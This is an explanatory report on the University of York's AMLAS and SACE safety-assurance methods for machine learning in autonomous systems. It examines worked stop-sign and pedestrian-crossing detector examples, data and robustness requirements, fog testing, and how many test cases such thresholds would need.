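# Case studies of the York AMLAS and SACE safety assurance methods in healthcare, driving and shipping

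## What AMLAS and SACE require, and what counts as a demonstrator

The University of York in England developed AMLAS and SACE, two methods for arguing that a system containing artificial intelligence is acceptably safe. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) deals with a single component trained on data, such as the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) deals with the whole system in its surroundings, such as a car on the road, a ship in a channel or an infusion pump on a ward. York published AMLAS in 2021 and SACE in 2022, both as guidance rather than binding standards.

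Researchers have tried the methods, or gathered material for them, in hospitals, on roads and at sea. The strength of the evidence from each project depends on what the methods require of a developer and how much of that the project did.

### Safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that regulations and standards for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require one. They think the format suits machine learning because the field has no settled safety practice. Without one, a developer cannot simply show that they followed the usual steps, and has to explain why the evidence is enough.

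Both methods use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to diagram arguments. A claim, called a goal, sits at the top. A strategy below it describes how the claim breaks down into smaller claims, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence, called a solution. Boxes at the side hold the context, assumptions and justifications.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), often uses the example of a robot that carries parcels around an office. Its developers might claim that the robot will not injure anyone on the third floor during working hours. The floor plan and the hours are context. The strategy is to argue over the ways the robot could hit a person, which gives two smaller claims, that the robot detects anyone in its path and that it stops before reaching them. Detection trials support the first claim,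 and braking measurements support the second. The second claim also assumes that the floor is dry, since wheels slip on a wet one. Anyone who doubts the case can point to the specific part they doubt. For example, if the cleaners mop at noon, the assumption fails, and even careful braking measurements no longer support the claim.

AMLAS and SACE supply argument patterns, which are GSN diagrams with gaps in curly brackets where developers fill in details such as the name of the system, its hazards or its test reports. Small black squares, called assurance claim points, mark parts of the diagram that need a further argument before a reader can trust them, for instance an argument that the list of hazards is complete. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in a system it does not fit can be dangerous. A completed pattern shows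 that a team has addressed the right questions, but the answers may still be poor.

### Learning from labelled examples

AMLAS is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples, which is called supervised learning. The developer collects *n* training pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). Each *x* is an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and each *y* is the right answer, usually a label that a person attached. An unknown function *f* links the two, so that y = f(x). Training is a search for a function *h* that approximates *f*. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the labels. The aim is generalisation, meaning that *h* also gives right answers for inputs outside the training pairs.

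The safety argument is hard because nobody ever writes *f* down. Conventional software has a detailed specification that a reviewer can compare with the program, but here a collection of examples replaces most of that specification. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) wrote *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* for "off-line" supervised learning, in which training ends before use begins. They expect some of the guidance, particularly on requirements and data, to help with other kinds of machine learning, such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions.

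### The six stages of AMLAS

Developers work through AMLAS alongside ordinary development, and return to an earlier stage whenever a later one reveals a weakness in it. The 2021 guidance has 17 activities in its six stages, and the 2025 journal version has 18. The first five stages contain 14 activities in both versions, so the extra one is in the final stage, deployment. At the end of every stage, the team fills in that stage's argument pattern with the documents it has just produced. A team that has trained and tested a model without writing the argument has therefore not finished any stage, even if it reports that it "used AMLAS".

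In the first stage, scoping, the team works out which safety requirements fall to the machine-learning component. It starts from the system safety requirements, which state what the whole system must do or avoid to keep hazards (potential sources of harm) under control, and from descriptions of the operating environment, the system and the component. For software that looks for cancer in X-ray images, Hawkins and colleagues want the team to record the clinical pathway and how closely an independent clinician scrutinises each result. Human oversight can reduce what is required of the software, but the team must also allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. The resulting requirements contain no machine-learning vocabulary. They support the top claim of the AMLAS case, which is that, in the defined environment, the component satisfies the safety requirements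 allocated to it. The AMLAS pattern records the correctness of those requirements as an assumption, which the wider system's safety case has to justify.

In the requirements stage, the team translates each allocated requirement into ML safety requirements, which are measurable criteria the model must meet. They must cover both performance and robustness, meaning the model's ability to cope with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. For the X-ray software, a performance requirement might set the share of cancers the model must find and the share of healthy patients it may wrongly flag, taking into account what human experts achieve. A robustness requirement might be that the results stay the same when an image is rotated by up to 15 degrees. General accuracy scores are not enough because some errors have worse consequences than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70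 is worse than reading it as 30. Expert reviewers then check the translation, or the team simulates a system that meets the requirements and observes the results. The resulting claim is that the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones and that the model satisfies them.

This translation is probably the step that depends most on judgement. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and what they manage to state as explicit requirements. When a doctor or driver performs the task, much of the intention can stay unspoken because society relies on an accountable person to interpret it. If software performs the task, someone has to set the thresholds during design.

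Data management takes the ML safety requirements as its input and produces data requirements under four headings:

- Relevance is the match between the data and the place of use. A system for British hospitals should learn from images that resemble those from the X-ray machines in British hospitals.
- Completeness is coverage of the conditions that can occur in operation.
- Accuracy concerns measurements and, above all, labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images by Krause and colleagues, in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.
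- Balance is the distribution of samples across classes and groups. In the data behind DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were male, although hospitals would use the model for both sexes.

Completeness quickly becomes unmanageable. Forty-three types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction already give 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues concede that most practical systems cannot cover every combination, and ask the team to find the gaps and explain why they do not undermine the system's safety.

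The team then assembles three data sets. Developers use the development data to train the model and the internal test data to compare candidate models. They do not see the verification data until they consider a model fit for release, because developers who know the cases can produce a model that passes those and fails others like them. The people who collect verification data should try to break the model with realistic cases. The 2021 guidance applies the data requirements to all three sets. In the 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues relax this for verification data, which must be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete, since difficult cases are over-represented on purpose. The stage also produces a report that justifies the data requirements, a log of how the team generated the data, and the results of the team's checks on the data. Together these support the claim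 that the data are sufficient to make a safe model possible, though no data set can guarantee one.

Model learning, the fourth stage, uses the ML safety requirements, the development data and the internal test data. It produces a model, internal test results and a log in which the developers justify their choices, such as the type of model, its settings and the software tools. Usually several candidate models pass, and somebody has to choose between them. The 2021 guidance gives the example of a model that sorts patients with retinal disease by urgency. It classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one human specialist did so 20 times on the same test, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show. The claim at this stage is that the development of the model was sufficient, in both its internal test results and the process the developers followed.

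Verification repeats the examination with the hidden data and with people sufficiently independent of the developers. The stakes determine how much independence is needed, from using data from other hospitals to using a separate team or organisation. Each ML safety requirement needs at least one verification activity, which can be a test or a formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that the model has some property. Proofs can be hard to relate to real conditions. For example, a safety engineer with a proof that a classification stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06 still knows little about how the model behaves in rain. The stage produces verification results and a log of how the team obtained them, and supports the claim that the model satisfies each ML safety requirement.

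The final stage, deployment, puts the model into the real system. Its inputs include the model, the system safety requirements and a set of operational scenarios, which for a diagnostic tool could be clinical pathways. The team predicts the model's errors, records them in an erroneous behaviour log and designs the system to tolerate them. It also arranges to monitor the assumptions behind the earlier stages. For example, if the developers verified a pedestrian detector only for daylight, the car should measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it fades. The team can test the integrated system in simulation, on real hardware or in a shadow deployment, where the new system runs in the real setting while an established one remains in use. Hawkins and colleagues also describe a six-month hospital trial in which retinal diagnosis software advises clinicians, who can overrule it.

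The claim is that the allocated safety requirements still hold after integration and throughout operation. To support the part about operation, a complete safety case needs evidence of observed behaviour, for which Hawkins and colleagues mostly refer the reader to other York material. The 2021 guidance is therefore less helpful to a project in live clinical use than to one still choosing its training data.

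### The SACE stages and the place of an AMLAS case

A component can meet all its requirements and still be part of a dangerous system. Richard Hawkins, who worked on both methods, argued in the University of York's announcement of SACE that assurance has to include the system's environment and the interactions between everyone and everything in it. SACE's eight stages and 31 activities run from the first concept of the system to the requirements for its sub-systems, and cover verification of both the sub-systems and the whole system.

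The first stage defines the operating context, meaning what the system does without human control, under which conditions, and in which scenarios. The guidance calls the description of conditions an operational domain model, while automotive engineers usually call it an operational design domain (ODD). If an ODD for the office robot mentions doors but not their material, the analysis will miss that some sensors cannot detect glass. Too much detail makes analysis intractable, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario for a setting as open as a city street.

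The team next looks for hazardous scenarios by examining the system's decisions. At each decision point, it sets out the true state of the world, what the system believes that state to be, and the system's options. A false belief can cause a hazardous scenario, but a decision can also be harmful when the belief is correct. For example, an automatic insulin pump might correctly register a rise in a patient's blood sugar but leave the infusion rate unchanged. A hazardous scenario in SACE therefore consists of an operating scenario, a state of the environment and a decision.

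The third stage produces a safe operating concept to address these scenarios. The concept consists of a definition of "sufficiently safe", system safety requirements and, where necessary, a smaller ODD for use after a failure. For example, a shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors may continue at low speed. SACE does not define "sufficiently safe" but takes a definition as an input. Such a definition can be hard to agree on. When the UK Law Commission asked the public to choose between three comparisons of automated cars with human drivers, none won a majority.

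The team repeats stages four to six as a loop at each level of the design, from the whole system down to its sub-systems. In safety requirements assurance (stage four), the team checks that the requirements at one level preserve the intent of those above. Design assurance (stage five) covers the architecture, including spare components, fault tolerance and independent monitors that watch the system while it runs. In hazardous failures management (stage six), the team looks for new dangers created by the design, such as a camera that works badly in low sun and lets a shuttle drift towards the footpath. The team may respond by adding a requirement or changing the design, and then starts the loop again.

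Stage seven deals with operation outside the ODD. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a ship that can navigate by itself only while the channel leaves a sufficient margin. It may keep control after the channel becomes too narrow, or give up control in a wide stretch when the crew is not ready. Handing over to a person takes time; the guidance mentions about 35 seconds for a driver to steady a car's steering. The team must show that the system recognises the boundary of its ODD, crosses it safely in both directions and follows a minimum-risk strategy outside it. In stage eight the team uses testing, formal verification or both to verify that the requirements at each level are met.

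The resulting safety case begins with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support this, one about operation inside the defined context and one about operation outside it. For operation inside the context, the developers argue that they have found the hazardous scenarios, that the safe operating concept deals with them and that the design satisfies the concept. They argue the last point for each requirement at each level of the design.

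When a team allocates a safety requirement to a component that uses machine learning, SACE allows the team to assure that component with AMLAS. The top claim of the AMLAS case, that the component satisfies its allocated requirements, then supports a requirement near the bottom of the SACE argument. AMLAS assumes that the allocated requirements are correct, and the team has to justify that assumption in the SACE case. If a project has only an AMLAS case, its conclusion depends on somebody having analysed the system properly.

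Even a complete SACE case containing complete AMLAS cases does not cover everything. SACE covers what developers do before deployment, not how safety is managed during operation. It applies to one system at a time, so it excludes the added risks of several autonomous systems working together, and it leaves legal and ethical questions to other guidance.

### The programme and three relations to the methods

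Both methods came out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York funded with £12 million. The programme ran from 2018 to 2023 and paid for 26 demonstrators, which are projects that try assurance methods on a concrete system, according to the university's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The university's *AAIP Demonstrators* lists eleven in health and social care, four in the automotive sector and three in the maritime sector. The other eight were in fields such as mining, farming, space and aviation.

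Not all 26 demonstrators can be counted as trials of AMLAS or SACE, because many could not have followed a method that had not yet been published. AMLAS appeared in February 2021, about halfway through the programme, with an afterword in which Hawkins and colleagues said they would validate the process on case studies in the coming months. SACE followed on 29 July 2022, when little more than a year of the programme remained. In its first version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022) also promised fuller examples from planned case studies. Version 1.1 of 27 July 2026, which mainly revises the verification stage, still contains that promise.

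A project can relate to the methods in three ways. Some projects supplied findings or examples for them. For example, sample requirements in the 2021 AMLAS guidance come from a 2020 study of pedestrian detection at crossings. Lydia Gauerhof of the engineering company Bosch wrote the study with several of the people who went on to write AMLAS. A project of this kind can show that a problem is real and how one team dealt with it, but not that the finished method works.

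Other projects applied part of a method, for instance by deriving safety requirements from hazards and testing a model against them. They are informative about the stages they cover, but less so about the links between stages. Much of the difficulty probably lies in those links, because a weak requirement in stage two of AMLAS carries through to the data, the tests and the final argument.

In a full application, a team goes through every stage, produces the documents and completes the argument. Only a full application can show that the method is workable from beginning to end, but it may not provide strong evidence about safety. For example, Paterson and colleagues use their road-sign example to illustrate AMLAS, and the safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system, relies on simulation. A study in a working hospital may cover only one stage and still reveal more about what happens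 to patients.

It also matters who applied the method. People who helped design it already know what each document is for, but an outside team has only the text, so an outside team's success is better evidence that the guidance is usable. Manufacturers' and project teams' opinions of the methods are also evidence of usability, but weaker.

Applications exist beyond healthcare, driving and shipping. A publication list of SCSC, the Safety-Critical Systems Club, includes a 2024 review of the use of SACE in nuclear robotics, with Hawkins and his York colleague Matt Osborne among its authors. The main case studies in the three settings are these:

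| Case study | Setting | Relation to the methods | Stages covered | Kind of evidence | York authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road-sign detection | Driving | AMLAS in full, as an illustration | All six | Worked example | Yes |
| Pedestrian detection at crossings | Driving | Fed AMLAS | Requirements, data, learning | Worked example with public video data | Yes |
| SMIRK emergency braking | Driving | AMLAS in full | All six | Simulation | No |
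| Driver attention and perception (SafeSCAD and other projects) | Driving | Fed the methods | Parts of stages | Simulator and road experiments | Yes, in SafeSCAD |
| Treatment recommendations for sepsis (AI Clinician) | Healthcare | AMLAS in part | Chiefly requirements, learning and verification | Retrospective patient data | Yes |
| AI-assisted prostate biopsy reporting | Healthcare | Applied in part, to an approved product at one site | Deployment | Observation in live hospital use | Yes |
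| Autonomous vessels (ALADDIN and other projects) | Shipping | Mostly fed the methods | Parts of stages | Component trials, hazard analyses, expert workshops | Not in ALADDIN |

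## Illustrative safety cases by the methods' authors: road signs and pedestrian crossings

Two driving examples from York show how to get from a hazard to requirements that a machine-learning model can meet. Paterson and colleagues (2025) took a stop-sign detector through all six AMLAS stages, but the car was hypothetical and they reported no measured results. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues wrote requirements for a pedestrian detector and compared them with real videos and a trained model, but stopped after the data and learning stages.

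A hypothetical example illustrates what each document should contain and lets readers check, without a car, whether one requirement follows from another. Because there is no detector to test, the example cannot show that a team could build one, what the work would cost or whether the result would be safe.

### From a missed stop sign to three thresholds

The stop-sign detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object in a video frame, and then gives each box a label such as "stop sign". The car combines the results from many frames in a database of nearby objects, which a decision component uses to control the steering and brakes. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. It is also dangerous if the detector gets a sign's location wrong. For example, a car on a motorway might brake hard for a sign that applies only to the exit.

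To limit missed signs, Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from a careful and competent human driver, and setting a permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles. The number of stop signs on those 1,000 miles then gives an acceptable probability of missing any one of them. The camera films each sign in many frames, so the team also works out how many frames the detector must get right before the decision component can respond. The car's top speed and its worst braking on a bad road determine how early that must happen. The example arrives at three system safety requirements:

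- SR1: the detector correctly detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability of identifying a stop sign on the planned route where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: the detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Paterson and colleagues identify the right quantities but give no values for human drivers' miss rate, the frequency of stop signs, speed or braking distance, so readers cannot check whether their reasoning supports the thresholds of 95% and 80 metres. For SR3 they mention only road layouts and the orientation of signs. The thresholds are best read as examples of the form a requirement should take.

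Even as examples, SR1 and SR2 depend heavily on the decision component. SR1 could mean 95% of the frames for each sign, or 95% of all frames. On the second reading, a detector would pass if it found nineteen signs out of twenty in every frame and never found the twentieth, perhaps because the paint had faded. The car would then drive through one stop sign in twenty. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so under SR2 a rate just under 1% permits about 1,000 false stop signs an hour. Whether the car brakes for any of them depends on how the decision component filters single frames, which the example doesn't specify.

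### One score for three requirements

The next step turns SR1 to SR3 into something a developer can measure on a model. Developers usually judge a bounding box by its intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection counts as correct if this ratio is high enough. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Reporting objects on weaker evidence usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under a graph of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over the object classes.

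The first ML safety requirement, MLR1, sets the mAP for stop signs at no less than 0.90. Paterson and colleagues chose mAP because it reflects missed signs, false alarms and position in a single number. However, a detector can reach that number and still violate SR1. For example, a detector that finds only 90% of the stop signs in the test frames, with no false alarms, has an average precision of 0.90. This satisfies MLR1, but the detector misses 10% of the signs and SR1 allows only 5%. Hawkins and colleagues had already warned in the 2021 guidance that over-reliance on a single measure can produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways. Later in the stop-sign example, developers return to the separate error rates to choose between candidate models. They plot missed signs against false alarms and pick a model that no other candidate beats on both.

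For position, Paterson and colleagues propose to calculate distances from the video images and show that a box bad enough to violate MLR1 also violates the 1.2-metre limit. A safety argument depends on the converse, that any sign more than 1.2 metres out of place counts as a failure under MLR1. This may be impossible to show, because overlap measures position in the image, not distance along the road. For example, a sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away is about 13 pixels wide in the image from a camera with 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree field of view. If the car judged distance from apparent size alone, an error of one pixel would change the estimated distance by about 6 metres, although the detected and true boxes would still overlap by about 85%. The team would need a better way to measure distance, such as a second camera, and a separate requirement for it.

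The second ML safety requirement, MLR2, covers robustness by extending MLR1 to six features of the operating environment. Rain, fog and the angle of glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration of the sign and damage to the sign have three each. Domain experts help to set the limits, but the levels of rain and fog are given only as "none", "low", "med" and "high", without measurements. It is also unclear whether the model must reach 0.90 in every combination of conditions or only on average.

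### Five data requirements

The team then derives data requirements from MLR1 and MLR2. Paterson and colleagues also describe how a team might answer each one, and the answers are more revealing than the requirements:

| Data requirement | Answer in the example | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images represent those from the car's own camera | A different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | Whether the two lenses distort images in the same way |
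| DR2: all signs are signs found on UK roads | German images, minus the signs that do not apply in the UK | Where the UK signs that Germany lacks will come from |
| DR3: each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | Training for the labelling staff and random checks of their work | How many labelling errors are acceptable |
| DR4: equal numbers of samples for every sign in the Highway Code | One merged class for rare wildlife warnings, and fewer speed-limit signs | Whether equal numbers make the car safer |
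| DR5: samples for each viable combination of the six features | Synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain | Which combinations are viable, and which are still missing |

DR5 is the most demanding. The six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. In the example, the team counts how many images show each level of each feature, and so discovers that too few show heavy rain. This count can miss combinations that are absent. For example, a collection may include many images of fog and many of damaged signs, but none of a damaged sign in fog.

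### Finding the fog level at which the detector fails

For verification, the team adds images at the extremes of each range and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. Paterson and colleagues want the detector to be no worse in fog than a highly competent driver. To find the level of fog at which it fails, they turn to DeepCert, a tool that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *DeepCert*. It mixes every pixel of an image with a uniform fog colour:

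x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here x is the original pixel, C is the colour of the fog, and ε runs from 0 (a clear image) to 1 (a solid block of colour). For each image, the tool keeps two values of ε, one at which the network still gives the right label and one at which it does not. It tests the midpoint, replaces one of the two values with it, and repeats until the gap is small enough (below 0.002 in the traffic-sign tests). The results for a whole test set form a curve of performance against the amount of fog.

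In the stop-sign example, the curve falls below the required mAP of 0.90 at ε = 0.5. Paterson and colleagues drew the curve as an illustration, not from measurements. They would accept the detector as robust to fog if the car will meet only values of ε below 0.5 in normal operation.

The results of the DeepCert study show why such a curve is useful. Paterson, Wu and colleagues trained six networks to classify seven kinds of German speed-limit sign in images of 32 × 32 pixels. On clear images the best network was right 98.8% of the time and the runner-up 98.4%, but in haze beyond an ε of about 0.7 the runner-up did better. A team that chose by the clear-image score would have picked the worse network for thick fog. Haze seemed to have almost no effect on accuracy for one kind of sign, but only because both networks gave that label to a plain block of colour.

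The search can also miss failures, because it assumes that a network that works at one fog level works at all lower levels. Formal verification avoids this by checking every level up to a limit. The two methods agreed on 30 speed-sign images, but in a second experiment, with small photographs of animals and vehicles, they disagreed about one picture of a truck. The search put the first error at ε = 0.365, while the formal method found one at 0.0723, after which the network classified the picture correctly again before failing a second time. Such proofs cover only the images the team checks, and Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques do not yet scale to many industrial networks. DeepCert's experiments also used classifiers, which label an image but do not locate anything in it. For the bounding boxes, Paterson and colleagues point to a separate formal method.

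A limit of 0.5 is also hard to interpret without relating it to real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones, whereas DeepCert applies the same ε to the whole image. In the usual optical model, an object's contrast shrinks exponentially with distance, and visibility is the distance at which 5% of it remains. For a sign 80 metres away, an ε of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. If visibility fell to 100 metres, ε for the same sign would be about 0.9, and it would fall to the detector's limit of 0.5 only when the car was about 23 metres from the sign. On these assumptions, the illustrative detector can handle only light fog. The ODD would have to exclude thicker fog, and the car would need a way to measure visibility.

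### Why a smaller model needs new tests

At the end of the example, the developers convert the detector to run on the small computer in the car. They train it with the software library TensorFlow, but the car's computer requires TensorFlow Lite, a version for devices with little memory and power. To convert the model, they store its internal numbers at lower precision, a step called quantisation.

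Rounding changes the calculations throughout the network. Most results will stay the same, but the converted model may miss a sign that the original only just detected, and these borderline cases are likely to occur in fog or glare. The converted model is a different function from the one the team verified, so neither the test scores nor a formal proof automatically applies to it. Paterson and colleagues therefore have the team rerun the verification on the car's hardware and show that the reduced model still meets SR1, SR2 and SR3. Comparing average scores before and after rounding would not be enough, since a small drop in the average could hide a large drop in fog.

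### Pedestrians at a crossing

Gauerhof and colleagues give more of their reasons. Their car drives itself on UK roads in daylight and variable weather, and must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They assume that people cross only at the crossing and that anyone within a metre of it intends to cross. The camera sits above the rear-view mirror and records 30 frames a second. They set three performance requirements:

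- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position.
- In a sequence of images, it does not miss any pedestrian in more than one frame in five.
- It determines each pedestrian's position to within 50 centimetres.

Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop, assuming that comfortable braking on a damp road reduces its speed by 20 km/h every second. At that rate, the car would stop in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, covering only 25 metres. The other 25 metres would leave 1.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian and decide to brake. So 50 metres may well be a sensible requirement, but it does not follow from the braking figures alone, which are the only reason given.

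The one-in-five limit has a similar problem. Gauerhof and colleagues justify it by saying that the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. That would support a ban on two misses in a row, but the one-in-five limit allows two successive misses in ten frames. They support the 50 centimetres only with their own assessment that it is a sufficient safety margin.

The last two requirements concern robustness. The detector must perform in every situation within the ODD, and it must keep performing when other components fail in defined ways, such as when scratches build up on the camera lens.

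The derivation of the data requirements is more convincing. Inaccurate labels would undermine the position limit of 50 centimetres, so each labelled box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than necessary. If a box left out an arm, a model could appear to meet the position limit while violating it. The 2021 AMLAS guidance reused the 10% figure as a requirement on the boxes the model produces, and the developers of the SMIRK braking system later reused crossing requirements.

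Gauerhof and colleagues then checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, against fourteen data requirements. They judged only two satisfied, those on the format of the images and the position of the camera. The gaps included:

- no UK locations, and none of the signal-controlled crossings that the British call pelican crossings;
- no fog, although the ODD included it, and no sunsets or variation in the position of the sun;
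- no people with disabilities, no variety of skin colour, nobody running and nobody with an umbrella;
- very few pedestrians as far away as 50 metres;
- no images that reflected component failures, and no record of how anyone had checked the labels.

Even the verdict on image format looks generous, because it depends on a compatible resolution, although Gauerhof and colleagues explain that lenses differ in distortion and colour errors, and mention elsewhere that the videos came from consumer cameras. The answer for DR1 in the stop-sign example is much the same.

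They also trained a network on the videos and measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-alarm rates. The rate was 29% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. It was 8% for unobstructed pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall, 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall, and 62% for pedestrians of that smaller size who were more than three-quarters hidden. With the 50-degree camera assumed earlier, an adult 50 metres away would be about 47 pixels tall. The safety requirement therefore applies to pedestrians at or below the smallest of these sizes, where the network performed worst.

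These averages do not show whether the network met the one-in-five limit, which applies to one pedestrian over a sequence of frames. Gauerhof and colleagues had no system for evaluating sequences. They also could not judge robustness, because the images covered five locations and most of the videos came from one of them. In snow, the network missed fewer unobstructed pedestrians in three of the four size groups they could compare, but the snow was on the ground, not falling.

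Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that a public data set like JAAD cannot satisfy their requirements, which they say they expected. This negative result is still the best evidence in either example that the approach is useful, because the written requirements gave the team a list of images to collect. Without them, the team might have just reported 29%. Nobody collected the images, so the study does not show how much a sufficient data set would cost.

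### How many test cases would be enough?

Neither example includes an estimate of how many test cases its thresholds require. The following calculation is this report's own.

Suppose that a detector truly misses a share p of stop signs, and that a team tests it on n signs, each independent of the others. The chance of no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

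(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the system misses none of 300 signs, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%.

If the team reads SR1 as a limit of 5% on missed signs, it needs to test the detector on 3/0.05 = 60 signs without a miss. That is easy to arrange, but the test covers either one set of conditions or a mixture, and the detector might fail badly in one of the conditions in the mixture. MLR2 extends the requirement to four levels of rain and four of fog, or sixteen combinations. Adding light, glare, obscuration and damage brings the total to 1,728.

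| Highest acceptable miss rate | Signs per condition | Signs for 16 kinds of weather | Signs for 1,728 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 960 | 103,680 |
| 1% | 300 | 4,800 | 518,400 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 48,000 | 5,184,000 |

All these figures assume that the detector misses no signs in the test. If it misses one, the test needs more than 90 signs instead of 60. A detector with a true miss rate of 4%, which satisfies the limit, would detect all 60 signs only about 9% of the time. Even a detector that misses one sign in a thousand has only a 38% chance of detecting all 960. In practice the team would have to allow some misses and test on more signs.

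Counting video frames instead of signs would overstate the evidence, because the frames are not independent. Frames of one sign show the same dirt in the same light, and a detector that succeeds in one frame will probably succeed in the next. A car that approaches a sign at 50 km/h from 80 metres away films it for almost six seconds, which at 30 frames a second gives about 173 frames. If the detector succeeded in all of them, the formula would give a miss rate below 2% from a single sign, but only by treating the frames as independent.

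Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per sign and ρ is the correlation between them. With 173 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 87, so all the frames from one approach to a sign count as about two independent tests. Still images can also overlap in this way. The German road sign dataset used in the DeepCert experiments groups its training images into runs of 30 that each show one physical sign, so the 1,980 training images of 30 km/h signs may come from as few as 66 signs.

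A team can avoid testing every combination of conditions by assuming that they act separately, for instance that rain does the same harm with or without glare, but it would need evidence for this assumption. The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Under AMLAS, testers should over-represent difficult cases, so the miss rate in verification is not an estimate of the miss rate on the road.

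### Kinds of uncertainty

More tests therefore remove only some of the doubt. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, distinguish three sources of uncertainty. The environment is too complex and unpredictable to describe completely. Observations are incomplete because sensors are imperfect and data sets contain only samples. The technical system is also uncertain because a trained model may react unpredictably to new inputs. All three contribute to what Burton and Herd call assurance uncertainty, a lack of confidence that the safety argument is complete and its evidence valid.

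They also use a distinction from ISO 21448, a standard for the safety of automated functions in road vehicles. A specification insufficiency is a fault in the requirements, while a performance insufficiency is a failure of the model to behave as it should. MLR1 has a specification insufficiency because it allows a detector to miss 10% of stop signs, and testing only against MLR1 will not reveal this fault. The crossing network has a performance insufficiency because it missed almost half of the small pedestrians.

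Burton and Herd call a model acceptably safe if, given the assumptions about its environment, it meets the safety requirements with a high enough probability. To calculate that probability, the team must weight each input by how often it occurs in the operational design domain (ODD). Nobody knows these frequencies for public roads, so testers estimate the failure rate from their samples. The rest of the argument must account for the difference between this estimate and the true rate.

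To judge the size of the gap, they borrow a scale of four levels from the economist Sheila Dow. It fits the stop-sign detector as follows:

1. Chance: the detector may find a sign on one journey and miss it on the next.
2. Statistical confidence: a limited number of tests leaves a margin of error, such as the 3/n bound.
3. The completeness and validity of the evidence: synthetic rain and German signs may not represent British roads.
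4. Knowledge of how the system and its environment work: the six features in MLR2 may not be the ones that matter.

The uncertainty at each level can range from mild to severe to complete ignorance. Burton and Herd want it to be no more than mild at all four levels before the argument is given high confidence. The calculation above covers only level two. A million signs would narrow the margin of error but would not help identify a seventh feature that nobody had thought of, such as stickers on signs.

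Burton and Herd's example is a pedestrian detector. Since nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like, they see a potential for severe uncertainty at level four. They suggest requiring the detector to find all obstacles, restricting the conditions in which the car operates, and continuing to gather evidence after deployment. The restrictions make the car less useful, but developers could relax them as evidence accumulates. This seems more promising than trying to fill every cell of a table with 1,728 combinations before deployment.

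### What Paterson and colleagues leave open

Paterson and colleagues name three questions that remain open in AMLAS, including how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements. The problem with MLR1 suggests that a team should set separate limits for missed signs, false alarms and position, and state them per sign as well as per frame. The team would also need a documented decision rule that connects these limits to what the car does.

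Another question is how to justify the desired properties of data from a safety perspective. For example, DR4 requires as many pictures of one sign as of another, but this requirement does not follow from any hazard. A team could reasonably collect more pictures of the signs that are most dangerous to miss. The crossing study does better, since a reader can trace its rule about bounding boxes back to the position of a pedestrian. But Gauerhof and colleagues ask for a "sufficient range" of weather, pedestrians and distances without saying how much is sufficient.

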